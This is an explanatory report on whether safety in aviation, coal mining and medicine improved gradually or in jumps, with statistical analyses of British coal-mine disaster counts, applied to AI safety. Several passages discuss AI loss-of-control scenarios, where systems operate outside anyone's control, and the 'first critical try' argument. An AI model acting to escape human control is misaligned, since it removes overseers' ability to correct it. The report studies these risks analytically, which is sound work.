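# Gradual and sudden progress in the safety of dangerous technologies, and what it suggests about AI

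## The question, and the terms needed to discuss it

Aircraft, railways, nuclear reactors and anaesthetics have all killed people, and all are far less dangerous now than when people first relied on them, but they improved at different paces. Airline travel has become safer gradually over half a century. MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) reports an estimate by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra that there was one death per 350,000 passenger boardings worldwide in 1968–1977 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Barnett suggests that better equipment, training and the work of regulators all contributed, though the study aimed more to measure the fall than to explain it. Other dangers seem to have dropped within a few years. Histories of steam boilers and railway brakes often say that accidents continued for decades until a government forced one remedy on the industry, and that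 deaths soon fell. Such accounts need checking against figures, because a fall described as sudden may have been gradual.

People who work on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) argue from both sorts of history. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, names aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* as fields from which it takes the practice of stacking several safeguards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI, uses some of the same fields as a warning. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, writes about lost space probes and the Chernobyl reactor, where engineers knew their subject well and still failed. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans.)

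This report asks two questions. The first is whether safety in the mature fields improved mainly through many small corrections after failures or through a few large steps. The second is whether AI meets the conditions under which safety improved in those fields. Accident records can answer much of the first question, but they can't settle the second, because a method that worked for airliners may have worked because of something particular to airliners, such as the fact that a crash leaves wreckage to examine and thousands of similar aircraft to fix.

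### Accidents, near misses and rates

A safety-critical technology is one whose failure can kill people or do comparable harm. In *Safety Critical Systems*, Knight widens the definition slightly to include serious damage to property or the environment, and gives medical devices, aircraft flight control, weapons and nuclear systems as examples. He adds that many ordinary information systems are becoming safety-critical too, because people can lose money and even their lives when these systems fail. Whether a technology is safety-critical therefore depends partly on how people use it. For example, a language model that can hardly hurt anyone by drafting birthday messages becomes safety-critical if a hospital lets it set drug doses.

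An accident is an event that did serious harm. Aviation authorities draw the line around the word with great care. Under the *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), which the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch uses, the clock for a crewed aircraft starts when anyone boards intending to fly and stops when everyone has got off. An event in that period is an accident if someone suffers a fatal or serious injury, if the aircraft sustains structural damage that would normally need major repair, or if the aircraft goes missing. More than 48 hours in hospital makes an injury serious; a simple fracture of a toe does not. The international rules, which BAAI's *Important Definitions Taken from ICAO Annex 13* reproduces for Malta, add that an injury is fatal if the person dies within thirty days. (ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency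 for civil flying.)

Thirty days is an arbitrary cut-off. ICAO's only stated reason for it is statistical uniformity, but that is sufficient. If one country counted deaths within a week of a crash and another counted deaths within a year, the second would look more dangerous even if the crashes were identical. If a country changed its cut-off halfway through a decade, its figures would jump even if safety had not changed.

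"Incident" is the broadest of these terms and covers any reportable safety event, harmful or not. ICAO, however, excludes accidents from the term, so aviation figures for incidents normally leave out crashes. A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but did not. The closest term in aviation is "serious incident". British examples include a near collision, a takeoff from a closed runway, and a cockpit fire, even if the crew put it out. According to ICAO's note, as given by BAAI, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result". Two aircraft on crossing paths may pass a hundred metres apart or collide, and the errors that brought them there can be identical.

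Medicine uses "near miss" less consistently. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) defines it as an act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not, whether because of chance, prevention or mitigation. The US Military Health System's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023) reserves the term for events that never reached the patient, and uses "no-harm event" for those that reached the patient but did no harm. If a pharmacist spots a wrong prescription before anyone fills it, that is a near miss under both definitions. If a nurse gives the wrong drug and the patient happens to tolerate it, that is a near miss only under the National Academies' definition, so two hospitals with the same mistakes could report quite different totals. The broader definition is more useful for comparing fields, but it groups the pharmacist's catch, which is evidence that a safeguard worked,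 with the nurse's error, which is evidence that every safeguard failed and the patient was lucky.

Counting accidents is not enough to tell whether a technology is getting safer, because the amount of use also changes. Exposure is the amount of use over which harm is counted, such as flights, operations or reactor-years (one reactor running for one year). The accident rate is the number of accidents or deaths divided by exposure. The invented airline industry in this table has ten accidents in every year shown.

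| Year | Flights | Average length | Accidents | Accidents per million flights | Accidents per billion miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 500 miles | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 15 | 2 million | 500 miles | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 30 | 2 million | 1,000 miles | 10 | 5 | 5 |

There are ten crashes in year 1 and ten in year 15, but the number of flights has doubled, so the chance that any one flight ends in an accident has halved. A newspaper reader who sees only the crash counts may well conclude that nothing has improved. The opposite error is possible between years 15 and 30, when the accident rate per mile halves again only because flights become longer. This example assumes that most of the danger lies in takeoff and landing, so a passenger who boards in year 30 is no safer than one who boarded in year 15.

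The choice of denominator can therefore create the appearance of improvement or hide a real one. Barnett prefers deaths per passenger boarding to deaths per mile or accidents per flight hour because it tells passengers their odds of dying on a given trip. The US Federal Highway Administration reviewed how road researchers treat exposure and found that they broadly agree on the idea but differ widely on how to measure it.

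One of the definitions in that review, which Hauer gave in 1982, treats each unit of exposure as a trial that either produces an accident or does not. If every flight has the same chance *p* of an accident, then *N* flights will produce about *N* × *p* accidents, and dividing the accidents by *N* gives back *p*. This works only if *p* does not depend on *N*, but it often does. If traffic on a road doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 vehicles a day and congestion slows everyone down, serious crashes might rise only from 10 to 15 a year. The crash rate would then fall by a quarter although nobody had improved the road, the cars or the drivers. Crowding can also raise the rate. Among 100 aircraft in the same airspace there are 4,950 pairs that might collide, and among 200 there are 19,900, about four times as many, so without better traffic control the danger per flight would rise.

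The number of victims can also grow while the accident rate falls. If people use a technology ten times as much and the accident rate halves, there will be five times as many accidents. An engineer could reasonably call this an improvement in safety, but a government dealing with the accidents would have reason to be alarmed.

### What the AI terms mean

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a typed question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most current models learn their abilities from data rather than following rules written by programmers. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A frontier model from three years ago is usually not one now. This turnover makes it hard to track an accident rate for AI over decades, because the models being studied keep being replaced.

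Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour and aims match what its developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, and that these can conflict. Alignment is also narrower than safety, because a system that helps a criminal does what its user wants but still causes harm. OpenAI lists human misuse and misaligned AI as separate kinds of failure, along with societal disruption, by which it means rapid change that raises social tensions or inequality. The vocabulary of accidents fits misuse and misalignment reasonably well, because an investigator can usually identify a specific event, but it fits disruption badly, because a change such as rising inequality has no single date and cannot be counted as an event.

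Deployment means putting an AI system into use where people outside the laboratory can reach it. This boundary is less definite than boarding an aircraft, because a system that can use tools and reach the internet may do damage while its developers are still testing it. Bengio and colleagues rightly define incident reporting to cover failures during development as well as after release.

Exposure, the denominator of a rate, is even harder to measure for AI. One could count users, conversations, or hours of activity by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human oversight. None of these is as natural a unit as a flight. An hour spent changing a power company's software is far more dangerous than an hour spent summarising documents, though both count as the same amount of use. Agents also interact with one another, so the risk per hour may rise as more of them operate,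 as it does for aircraft in crowded airspace. There is also no good count of accidents. Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-related harms remain limited for most risks.

### Capability, safety and survival

Arguments about whether AI safety can be achieved gradually often fail to distinguish three questions: whether AI capability grows gradually, whether safety improves gradually, and whether failures are survivable.

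Capability is what a system can do and how well it does it. Bengio and colleagues write that progress in AI capability up to 2030 could level off, slow down, continue at its present pace or accelerate dramatically. OpenAI used to expect a single moment at which AI went from toy problems to changing the world. It now sees a series of increasingly useful systems, with artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at almost all mental work) as one point along the way.

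Safety is a different quantity from capability and need not follow the same curve. Capability might rise a little every month for ten years while safety stayed the same, and then safety might improve all at once because somebody found a better training method or a legislature banned a dangerous use. OpenAI writes that in a continuous world the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. This draws a conclusion about how safety improves from a claim about capability, and that inference needs its own support. OpenAI also recalls that people in the field who expected continuous progress saw the release of ChatGPT as a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden jump saw it as a setback for safety.

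For the purpose of learning, a failure is survivable if it leaves people who could correct its cause alive, in control and with enough time. An airliner crash may kill everyone on board, but the investigators, the manufacturer and the regulator remain and can correct the fault. Yudkowsky draws the same distinction about Mars Observer, a NASA probe that lost contact with Earth. Its loss was final for the managers and scientists who had staked part of their careers on it, but obviously not for humanity. Many AI researchers worry about a failure that would not be survivable in this sense. Bengio and colleagues describe a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI puts "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" at the far end of its range of risks.

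Whether a change is gradual is a separate question from whether failures can be survived. Mars Observer had been flying for 330 days when its controllers lost contact, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The journey was gradual, but no one could go out and repair the probe. A sudden change can also be fairly harmless. If a program became unbeatable at chess overnight, it would disrupt some tournaments but cause little other harm.

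An accident rate is also less useful when the first accident may not be survivable, because a rate describes a long run of trials that continues after each failure. Suppose a technology has a 1 per cent chance of a major accident each year. If the accidents are survivable, there will be about one a century, and engineers can study it and bring the rate down. If the first one ends everything, the same annual risk gives about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a century (0.99 to the power of 100), and no engineer could learn from the accident.

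The two main positions on AI safety are OpenAI's and Yudkowsky's. OpenAI holds that developers can make AI safe through iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in stages and using what goes wrong to make the next system safer. Yudkowsky holds that developers would have to get superintelligent AI right on the "first critical try", the first occasion when a failure would be irrecoverable, because a sufficiently serious mistake would leave nobody to correct it. He does not claim that capability must arrive in one jump, so someone can believe, like OpenAI, that AI improves gradually and still agree with him about the danger.

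## Gradual and sudden progress: definitions and how to measure them

In this report, incremental progress means improvement through many small changes, none of which moves the outcome far from its earlier trend. A discontinuity is a jump in a measure, and its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same change. People also call progress "sudden" when it is fast, surprises them, or follows a famous invention, but none of these is quite what matters for how safety improved.

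Both definitions refer to the earlier trend, so speed alone doesn't determine which one applies. If an accident rate falls by 20 per cent every year for thirty years, it ends up about 800 times lower through incremental progress alone. If a rate has been falling by 0.1 per cent a year and then drops by 5 per cent in a single year, that is a discontinuity of about 50 years, though hardly anyone outside the industry would notice. A trend can also bend, so that a slow fall becomes a fast one without a jump. A bend may save more lives than a jump because its benefit keeps growing.

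### Knowledge, practice and outcome

Arguments about whether safety came suddenly often mix up knowledge, practice and outcomes, which can change at different times. Knowledge improves suddenly when someone invents or discovers something. Practice changes suddenly when many people start doing something differently, for example because a law requires it. The outcome, which here means the accident rate, improves suddenly only if people quickly start getting hurt less often. The miners' safety lamp was new knowledge, its use underground was a change in practice, and fewer deaths from explosions would have been a change in outcome.

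Suppose a new device prevents 80 per cent of the accidents in any factory that has it. If 5 per cent of factories install the device each year, the industry's accident rate falls by 4 per cent of its original level every year for twenty years. If a law makes every factory install it on the same day, the rate drops by 80 per cent that day. The invention is equally sudden in both cases, and only the speed of adoption differs. A law can fail to produce a sudden drop, for instance if inspectors don't enforce it or it covers only new machines.

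Conversely, gradual improvement in a technology can suddenly change what people can do with it. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919. Aircraft had been gaining speed and range for years, but this didn't affect the speed record for crossing the ocean until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. By then aircraft were so much faster than ships that the first crossing's average speed was about four times that of the fastest liner. Some safeguards probably have similar thresholds. For example, a distress radio is of little use to a ship until enough other ships carry one.

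### The halving time

The simplest kind of incremental progress is a fall by the same percentage every year:

*r*(*t*) = *r*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

In this formula *r*₀ is the accident rate at the start, *t* is the number of years since then, and *h* is the halving time, the number of years the rate takes to fall by half. After 2*h* years, a quarter of the original rate remains. The rate falls each year by a fraction 1 − 2^(−1/*h*), so a halving time of ten years means a fall of 6.7 per cent a year.

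An industry that starts with 80 accidents per million operations and halves its accident rate every ten years will have rates of 40, 20, 10 and 5 after successive decades. On a graph with a linear scale, the line falls by 40 in the first decade and by only 5 in the fourth, so it looks as if there was a sudden improvement early on and little progress afterwards. A historian using this graph could easily credit the whole improvement to a law that took effect near the beginning.

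A logarithmic scale removes this illusion because equal distances on it represent equal ratios, so the drop from 80 to 40 takes up as much height as the drop from 10 to 5. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the formula into log₂ *r*(*t*) = log₂ *r*₀ − *t*/*h*, which is a straight line that falls by 1/*h* each year. On such a graph, a steady percentage fall appears as a straight line, a change of pace as a bend, and a discontinuity as a break in the line.

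The halving time can also be used to measure the size of a discontinuity in years. If a rate with a halving time of 10 years falls from 8 to 1 in one year, it has halved three times, which would have taken 30 years on the old trend. The fall took one year, so the discontinuity is 29 years.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI is likely to develop, searched the history of technology for jumps of this sort to help judge whether AI performance might jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken a hundred years at the old pace but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The group calls a jump of ten to a hundred years moderate and one of more than a hundred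 years large. It calls a jump robust if a researcher subjectively judged that the new point clearly departed from an established trend.

Under AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a century without progress followed by all the expected progress at once does not count as a discontinuity, because the method subtracts the years that actually passed. An industry that neglected a remedy for thirty years and then caught up might therefore show no discontinuity, even though its workers would see deaths fall abruptly.

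The researchers examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found ten events that produced a large, robust jump in at least one trend. One was the atomic bomb, which advanced the energy released per weight of explosive by about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier pace. Others included the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. On average, large, robust jumps made up about 14 per cent of the total progress in a trend. The other 86 per cent includes smaller jumps and possible jumps in trends too ragged for anyone to be sure, as well as smooth progress.

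These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers picked trends that looked discontinuous. They gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, questions posted online and a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore describes its result as a "loose upper bound" on the frequency of discontinuities in similar trends. There is a smaller bias the other way, because AI Impacts followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside that period.

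The size of a jump also depends on the shape of trend the researcher assumes. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size. But the record of British warships fits a curve that accelerates towards infinite size in the late 1860s, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve.

For safety, it matters more where the jumps occurred. Of the 16 trends that AI Impacts classed as features of a product, such as the size of a ship or the height of a building, 13 had a discontinuity of at least ten years. So did two of the six trends that came closer to measuring how well a product did its job, and one of the eight in less common categories, which include measures of a whole industry or society. The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense, because a single ship can set a size record, whereas a national death rate averages over everyone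 in the country. An accident rate is a similar kind of average, but none of the 21 areas was an accident rate.

### Penicillin and syphilis

The closest case in the collection is deaths from syphilis in the United States. Penicillin was an unusually sudden medical advance. American factories began mass-producing it between 1942 and 1944, and doctors soon preferred it for syphilis. Yet AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) found no jump worth more than ten years of progress in US syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015. The largest departure from trend was a drop worth five years of progress in about 1940. Penicillin can't have caused that drop, because in June 1942 there was still only enough American penicillin for ten patients. A national campaign of education, testing and treatment had begun in 1938 and may have helped, though AI Impacts admits that the timing is strange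 and that it may have misunderstood something.

Reported cases fell by about 80 per cent over fifteen years, a halving time of about six and a half years. That is fast, but no single year's fall amounted to a jump of ten years. This evidence is weaker than that on deaths because the researchers had only three years of earlier case figures from which to estimate a trend.

Penicillin improved treatment mainly by allowing more patients to complete it. Among patients who completed the older treatment, a course of arsenic and bismuth lasting about a year, doctors reported cure rates above 90 per cent. Early results for penicillin were around 85 per cent, although the two figures may not measure exactly the same thing. But the older treatment was long and toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them, so it might have cured about 23 out of 100. Penicillin took about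 eight days, so nearly all of the 100 could finish, and about 85 might be cured.

Syphilis deaths could not have fallen at once even if every new patient had started taking penicillin on the same day. Peterman and Kidd write in *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015* that before penicillin the disease killed 10 per cent of those infected within 40 years, and that late complications such as damage to the heart and arteries were still common in the 1950s. Some people who died in 1950 had caught the disease decades earlier. Deaths can therefore fall slowly even when treatment improves suddenly, so finding out whether treatment improved suddenly requires looking at treatment itself.

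### Coal-mine disasters in Britain

We can test the idea of a sudden fall directly with data on British coal mining. Statisticians have used its record of disasters for decades to try out methods of detecting change. Reed College's *British Coal Mine Disasters* gives the number of accidents that killed ten or more people in each year from 1851 to 1962. The series therefore leaves out an accident that killed nine, and counts one that killed hundreds the same as one that killed ten.

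Of the 191 disasters, 127 happened in the 41 years up to 1891, or 3.1 a year, and 64 in the following 71 years, or 0.9 a year. These two averages alone are poor evidence of a sudden drop, because any falling series has a higher average in its earlier part. A steady percentage fall fitted to the same data would give about 116 disasters by the end of 1891 and 75 afterwards. A fair test has to compare how well a sudden drop and a steady fall each fit the data year by year.

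The usual tool is the Poisson model, which treats disasters as independent events that occur at some average yearly rate λ. The probability of exactly *y* disasters in a year is then e^(−λ) × λ^*y* / *y*!, and its logarithm is *y* ln λ − λ − ln *y*!. The last term doesn't depend on the rate, so one can drop it when comparing models. Without that term, a year with three disasters scores about 0.3 at an average rate of 3.1 and about −1.2 at a rate of 0.9. The difference of 1.5 means three disasters are about four and a half times as probable at the higher rate. The sum of these scores over all 112 years is the log-likelihood (without its factorial terms), and a higher value (here, one closer to zero) indicates a better fit.

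The comparison needs three models. One has a constant rate. Another has a rate that falls by the same percentage each year. In the third, which Akman and Raftery (1986), in *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process*, set out formally, the rate has one value up to some date and a different value afterwards. Fitting each of them as well as possible to the yearly counts gives these results:

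| Model | Best fit | Numbers fitted | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 1.7 a year throughout | 1 | −89.05 |
| Steady fall | 1.8% a year, from 4.0 to 0.5 (halving time about 38 years) | 2 | −58.55 |
| One step | 3.1 a year to 1891, then 0.9 | 3 | −54.05 |

The steady fall fits better than the constant rate by 30.5 units, which makes the observed counts more than ten trillion times as probable. The step fits better than the steady fall by a further 4.5 units, a factor of about 90. Adding a gradual slope to the step improves the fit by only about 0.6 units, so there is little sign of a steady decline on top of the drop.

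Grouping the counts into longer periods makes it easier to see why the step wins:

| Period | Disasters | Expected from steady fall | Expected from one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1851–1870 | 64 | 67 | 62 |
| 1871–1890 | 61 | 47 | 62 |
| 1891–1910 | 23 | 32 | 20 |
| 1911–1930 | 12 | 22 | 18 |
| 1931–1950 | 27 | 15 | 18 |
| 1951–1962 | 4 | 7 | 11 |

The steady-fall model is wrong mainly in 1871–1890, when it predicts a decline in disasters but they barely declined. Neither it nor the one-step model predicts that the count would more than double between 1911–1930 and 1931–1950. Lancaster University's *Yearly Coal Mining Disasters* compared models with different numbers of steps and found that four steps, in 1892, 1897, 1930 and 1948, fitted very slightly better than five. The one-step model is therefore also a simplification, and it has been shown to fit better than only one simple alternative.

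The factor of 90 also overstates the evidence for the step, because the fitting procedure chose the best-fitting date. If there was no step, the date means nothing, but a search through 111 possible dates will still find one that fits fairly well by luck. Loader (1992), in *A Log-Linear Model for a Poisson Process Change Point*, notes that the standard theory of such tests is invalid for this reason or closely related ones, and uses other methods to judge whether a step is necessary. A rough correction is to average the step model's likelihood over all the possible dates instead of taking the best one. This reduces its advantage from a factor of 90 to about 3 (from 4.5 to about 1.2 in log-likelihood). The correction somewhat understates the evidence for the step, because the steady-fall model still uses its best halving time instead of an average. The right factor is probably somewhere between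 3 and 90, and a modest preference for the step seems reasonable.

### Why the coal record leaves room for dispute

Even if there was a drop, it may have taken anywhere from one year to about ten. A step placed after any year from 1886 to 1893 fits within 2 units of the best-fitting step. The counts for 1887 to 1891 were 2, 1, 3, 2 and 2, an average of 2, midway between the earlier and later rates. Either a change spread over several years or a few lucky years followed by a sudden change would produce counts like these.

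Researchers who analysed the same series disagree about whether the change was sudden or gradual. *Scalable Gaussian Processes for Characterizing Multidimensional Change Surfaces* (2015) estimated that the change took 11.3 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent complete. *Variational Inference for Gaussian Process Modulated Poisson Processes* (2014) estimated that the rate declined throughout 1870–1890. The raw counts support this only in part, with 33 disasters in 1861–1870, 35 in 1871–1880 and 26 in 1881–1890. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) treats uncertainty about the date of the change as a sign of continual decline. That inference is weak because, with only about three disasters a year, the date of even a sudden change would be uncertain.

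The answer can depend on what the analyst assumes before looking at the data. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) fitted the counts under three different assumptions about how the rate changes from year to year. Two of them produced a gradual decline. The third, which assumes that most changes are tiny and a few are very large, produced a sharp drop in the late 1880s, but a looser setting made that decline look more gradual too. The paper favors the sharp version, partly because of what historians know about safety changes in the industry at the time. That is a reasonable way to choose a curve, but citing the curve afterwards as evidence that those safety changes worked suddenly would be circular.

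The cause of the fall is as unclear as its speed. *Fast and scalable non-parametric Bayesian inference for Poisson point processes* (Gugushvili, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2018) summarises another 1986 paper, in which Raftery and Akman attribute most of the fall to an abrupt decrease around 1887–1895. They suggest two reasons: a decline in labour productivity from the end of the 1880s, and the founding of the Miners' Federation, a trade union, in 1889. Others credit the Coal Mines Regulation Acts of 1872 and 1887, the second of which took effect on 1 January 1888. A step after 1887 scores −54.9, a step after 1889 scores −54.5 and the best step, after 1891, scores −54.05. These differences are too small to separate the effect of the law from that of the union. If falling productivity was the main reason, the number of disasters fell partly because there were fewer opportunities for them,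 and we can learn little about safety rules from the drop.

A more basic problem is that these figures are counts, not rates. Gugushvili and colleagues point out that a more precise analysis would adjust for the industry's size, and that neither they nor the earlier studies they cite did so. If the number of miners grew between 1851 and 1891, the danger to each miner was falling even while the count stayed level. The apparent forty years of stagnation followed by a sudden drop might then be a long decline that was steeper in the middle.

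AI Impacts' measure does not show a definite jump either. The number of disasters fell from 64 in 1851–1870 to 61 in 1871–1890, a pace at which it would take nearly 300 years to halve. The drop from 3.1 disasters a year to 0.9 is a discontinuity of about 500 years against that trend. But if three more disasters had occurred in 1871–1890, the earlier trend would have been flat and the discontinuity infinite. Given chance variation, the counts are also compatible with an underlying fall of about 2 per cent a year before 1891, which would make the discontinuity only about 60 years.

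The coal series is therefore good evidence that disasters became much less frequent and that much of the change came within a decade or so of 1890. It can't show whether the change took one year or ten, or whether Parliament caused it. Employment figures would help answer the first question. For the second, it would help to know when individual mines changed their practices, and whether disasters fell first in the mines that changed first.

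More accidents would also make the comparison clearer. With ten times as many disasters in the same pattern, the step's lead over the steady fall would have been about 45 units instead of 4.5. So the safer a technology becomes, the longer it takes to tell from its accident record whether the latest reform worked. In an industry with one disaster a year, a reform that halves the danger would leave about five disasters in the next decade instead of ten, but even without the reform, chance would produce five or fewer about 7 per cent of the time.

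## How engineers and organisations learn from failure, and when they do not

Accident statistics can show that an industry became safer, but as the coal record illustrates, they often can't show why. Following what people do after a failure may be more informative. *Learning from Incidents* (Cooke, 2003) treats such learning as a process of continuous improvement. In the simplest form of this learning loop, people notice that something has gone wrong, investigate it, correct the cause and spread the correction to everyone who needs it.

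People keep using a technology while engineers learn from its failures, so the speed of learning matters. Suppose a flaw in one type of aircraft causes a crash once in every million flights, and airlines fly that type two million times a year. If it takes two years to find the flaw and modify every aircraft, there will be about four more crashes in the meantime.

### The six conditions

Learning from failure depends on six conditions. The failure must be visible and survivable, investigators must be able to find its cause, and a fix must exist. The fix must reach the other people who need it, and the next design must be similar enough to the last one for the lesson to apply.

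Rocket launches easily meet the condition of visibility because their failures are high profile and hard to conceal, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). Other failures look like ordinary bad luck, as when a drug error kills a patient who was already very ill. According to Rudolph (2002), warning signs in complex systems whose parts quickly affect one another are often invisible or fit no existing category.

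Finding the cause is harder when there is someone obvious to blame. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) reports an example from an airline executive, whose company had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics who had checked an engine warning light forgot to replace some covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline could have stopped at blaming the pilot and the mechanics, but it looked further and found that all of them had been hurrying because the company treated on-time departure as a key goal.

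Sometimes people know the cause of a failure but can't obtain the fix. After the airship *Hindenburg* burned in 1937, its operators knew that hydrogen was dangerous and that helium doesn't burn, but the United States controlled nearly all the world's helium and in the end would not sell it to Germany. In other cases a fix is available but not everyone adopts it. Haunschild and Sullivan mention that British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector in 1995, and that Air France, which flew the same aircraft, had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. This does not show that the changes would have prevented the crash.

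Design stability means keeping a design largely unchanged so that lessons from its past failures still apply. However, it may preserve hazards that only a new design could remove. Survivability means that a failure leaves people able to respond. Without it, learning ends, whereas failing to meet any of the other conditions wastes one lesson.

The loop works only when all six conditions are met, so moderate weaknesses in each of them together make it much less reliable. If each condition held for 90 per cent of failures, independently of the others, all six would hold for only 53 per cent.

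Even a loop that always works leaves rare faults in place for a long time. If engineers permanently remove each fault the first time it causes a failure, a fault with a small probability λ of causing a failure per use has a probability of about e^(−λ*t*) of remaining after *t* uses. The expected failure rate is then the sum of λe^(−λ*t*) over all the original faults. Suppose a machine has three faults, which cause failures once in 100 uses, once in 10,000 and once in a million. After 10,000 uses, the most common fault has almost certainly gone, the middle one has a 37 per cent chance of remaining, and the rarest has a 99 per cent chance. The expected failure rate has fallen from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 26,000, but if the rarest fault is also the deadliest, the risk of the deadliest failure has hardly changed.

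### Practice, near misses and anticipation

People also improve through practice, without failing. Economists have observed that the cost of making something tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time total past production doubles. Haunschild and Sullivan found that the accident rate of US airlines from the 1950s to the 1990s followed a similar curve as flying experience grew. This curve alone is poor evidence of learning from failure, since the airlines were also getting practice and buying better aircraft. To isolate the effect of failures, researchers have to compare organisations with similar amounts of experience but different numbers of failures.

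Organisations can learn from near misses without waiting for an accident, and near misses are usually more common. The nine largest US airlines averaged 3.1 accidents and 18 serious incidents each per year in 1986–1996. According to Risk and Regulation's *The invisible work of risk management*, most flight safety investigators work inside airlines and spend much of their time on reports of minor incidents and near misses.

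Anticipation means finding and removing a hazard by analysis or testing before it causes an accident. Airlines do this by simulating emergencies, though Haunschild and Sullivan point out that there are far too many combinations of events to simulate them all. Anticipation also depends partly on past failures. An instructor who makes pilots rehearse an engine fire on takeoff probably chose that emergency because engines have caught fire on takeoff before.

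### Do organisations improve after they fail?

Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether airlines learn more from accidents and incidents with varied causes. They studied US airlines from 1983 to 1997 and used 1,781 observations, each covering one airline in one year. They sorted causes into 23 categories and measured variety with the formula

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of causes in category *i*. If every cause falls into one category, *H* is 0. If the causes divide equally among four categories it is 1.39, and among sixteen it is 2.77.

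Airlines whose recent accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer such events. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, about a fifth of the average rate of 4.07. The same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that varied causes lead investigators to look beyond the pilot for what the events have in common, as with the hurried departures. The result for variety across events needs some caution, because an airline with more events has more chances to collect different causes, and the number of events and the variety of causes were strongly correlated (0.82).

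Another of their results complicates a simple picture of the loop. Airlines that had experienced more events with a particular cause did not have fewer events with that cause later, unless the events had a single cause. The large major carriers also did not benefit from variety. They improved instead as the whole industry gained experience, perhaps by learning from other airlines, although new technology and tighter regulation would produce the same pattern.

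*Failing to learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010) compared how organisations learn from failure and from success, using orbital launches between 1957 and 2004. It found that organisations learned more effectively from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. The size of the failure also affected how well they learned.

A common method for studying how organisations learn from failure can find learning where there is none. The method counts an organisation's past successes and past failures and uses both totals to predict whether its next attempt will fail. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied it to random series of 1,000 attempts, each with the same 1 per cent chance of failure, so there was nothing to learn. In most of the series, past failures still seemed to improve performance to a statistically significant degree.

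The reason is arithmetical. A series can be divided into stretches that each end with a failure. Within a stretch, the number of past failures stays the same while the number of past successes grows, so the failure comes when the number of successes is highest. The fitted equation therefore associates past successes with a higher risk. Since the overall risk isn't rising, the equation must offset this by associating each past failure with a lower risk, which is the same pattern that learning would produce.

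The paper lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that use this method. Their result may still be right, since other features of their analysis could have reduced the bias, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The list also includes Haunschild and Sullivan's study, but this is less justified because they counted only events from the previous three years, which is close to the remedy the paper recommends. Luck is probably a bigger problem for their study, since an airline that has had an unusually bad three years will tend to do better afterwards even if it has learned nothing.

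*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* then tried its remedy on about 111,600 liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011. The usual method seemed to show strong learning from patients' deaths, but it produced an effect twice as large from random data. With the remedy, the apparent learning disappeared. If a patient died within a day of a transplant, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die within a day, with a risk of nearly 2 per cent instead of just over 1. Something temporary, such as a shortage of experienced staff, might have affected both patients. But the test covered only the next ten operations, so it would miss a lesson that took a hospital a year to put into practice.

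The paper singles out a study of heart surgeons by KC, Staats and Gino, published in 2013, as a notable exception to the usual findings. It covered 6,516 minimally invasive operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years, and about 3 per cent of the patients died in hospital. The study adjusted for each patient's health and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals. Its estimates imply the following changes in the odds that a surgeon's next patient would die:

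| Earlier operation | Change in odds of death |
|---|---|
| Surgeon's own patient died | 19% higher |
| Surgeon's own patient survived | 0.7% lower |
| Colleague's patient died | 3.5% lower (weak evidence) |
| Colleague's patient survived | No clear change |

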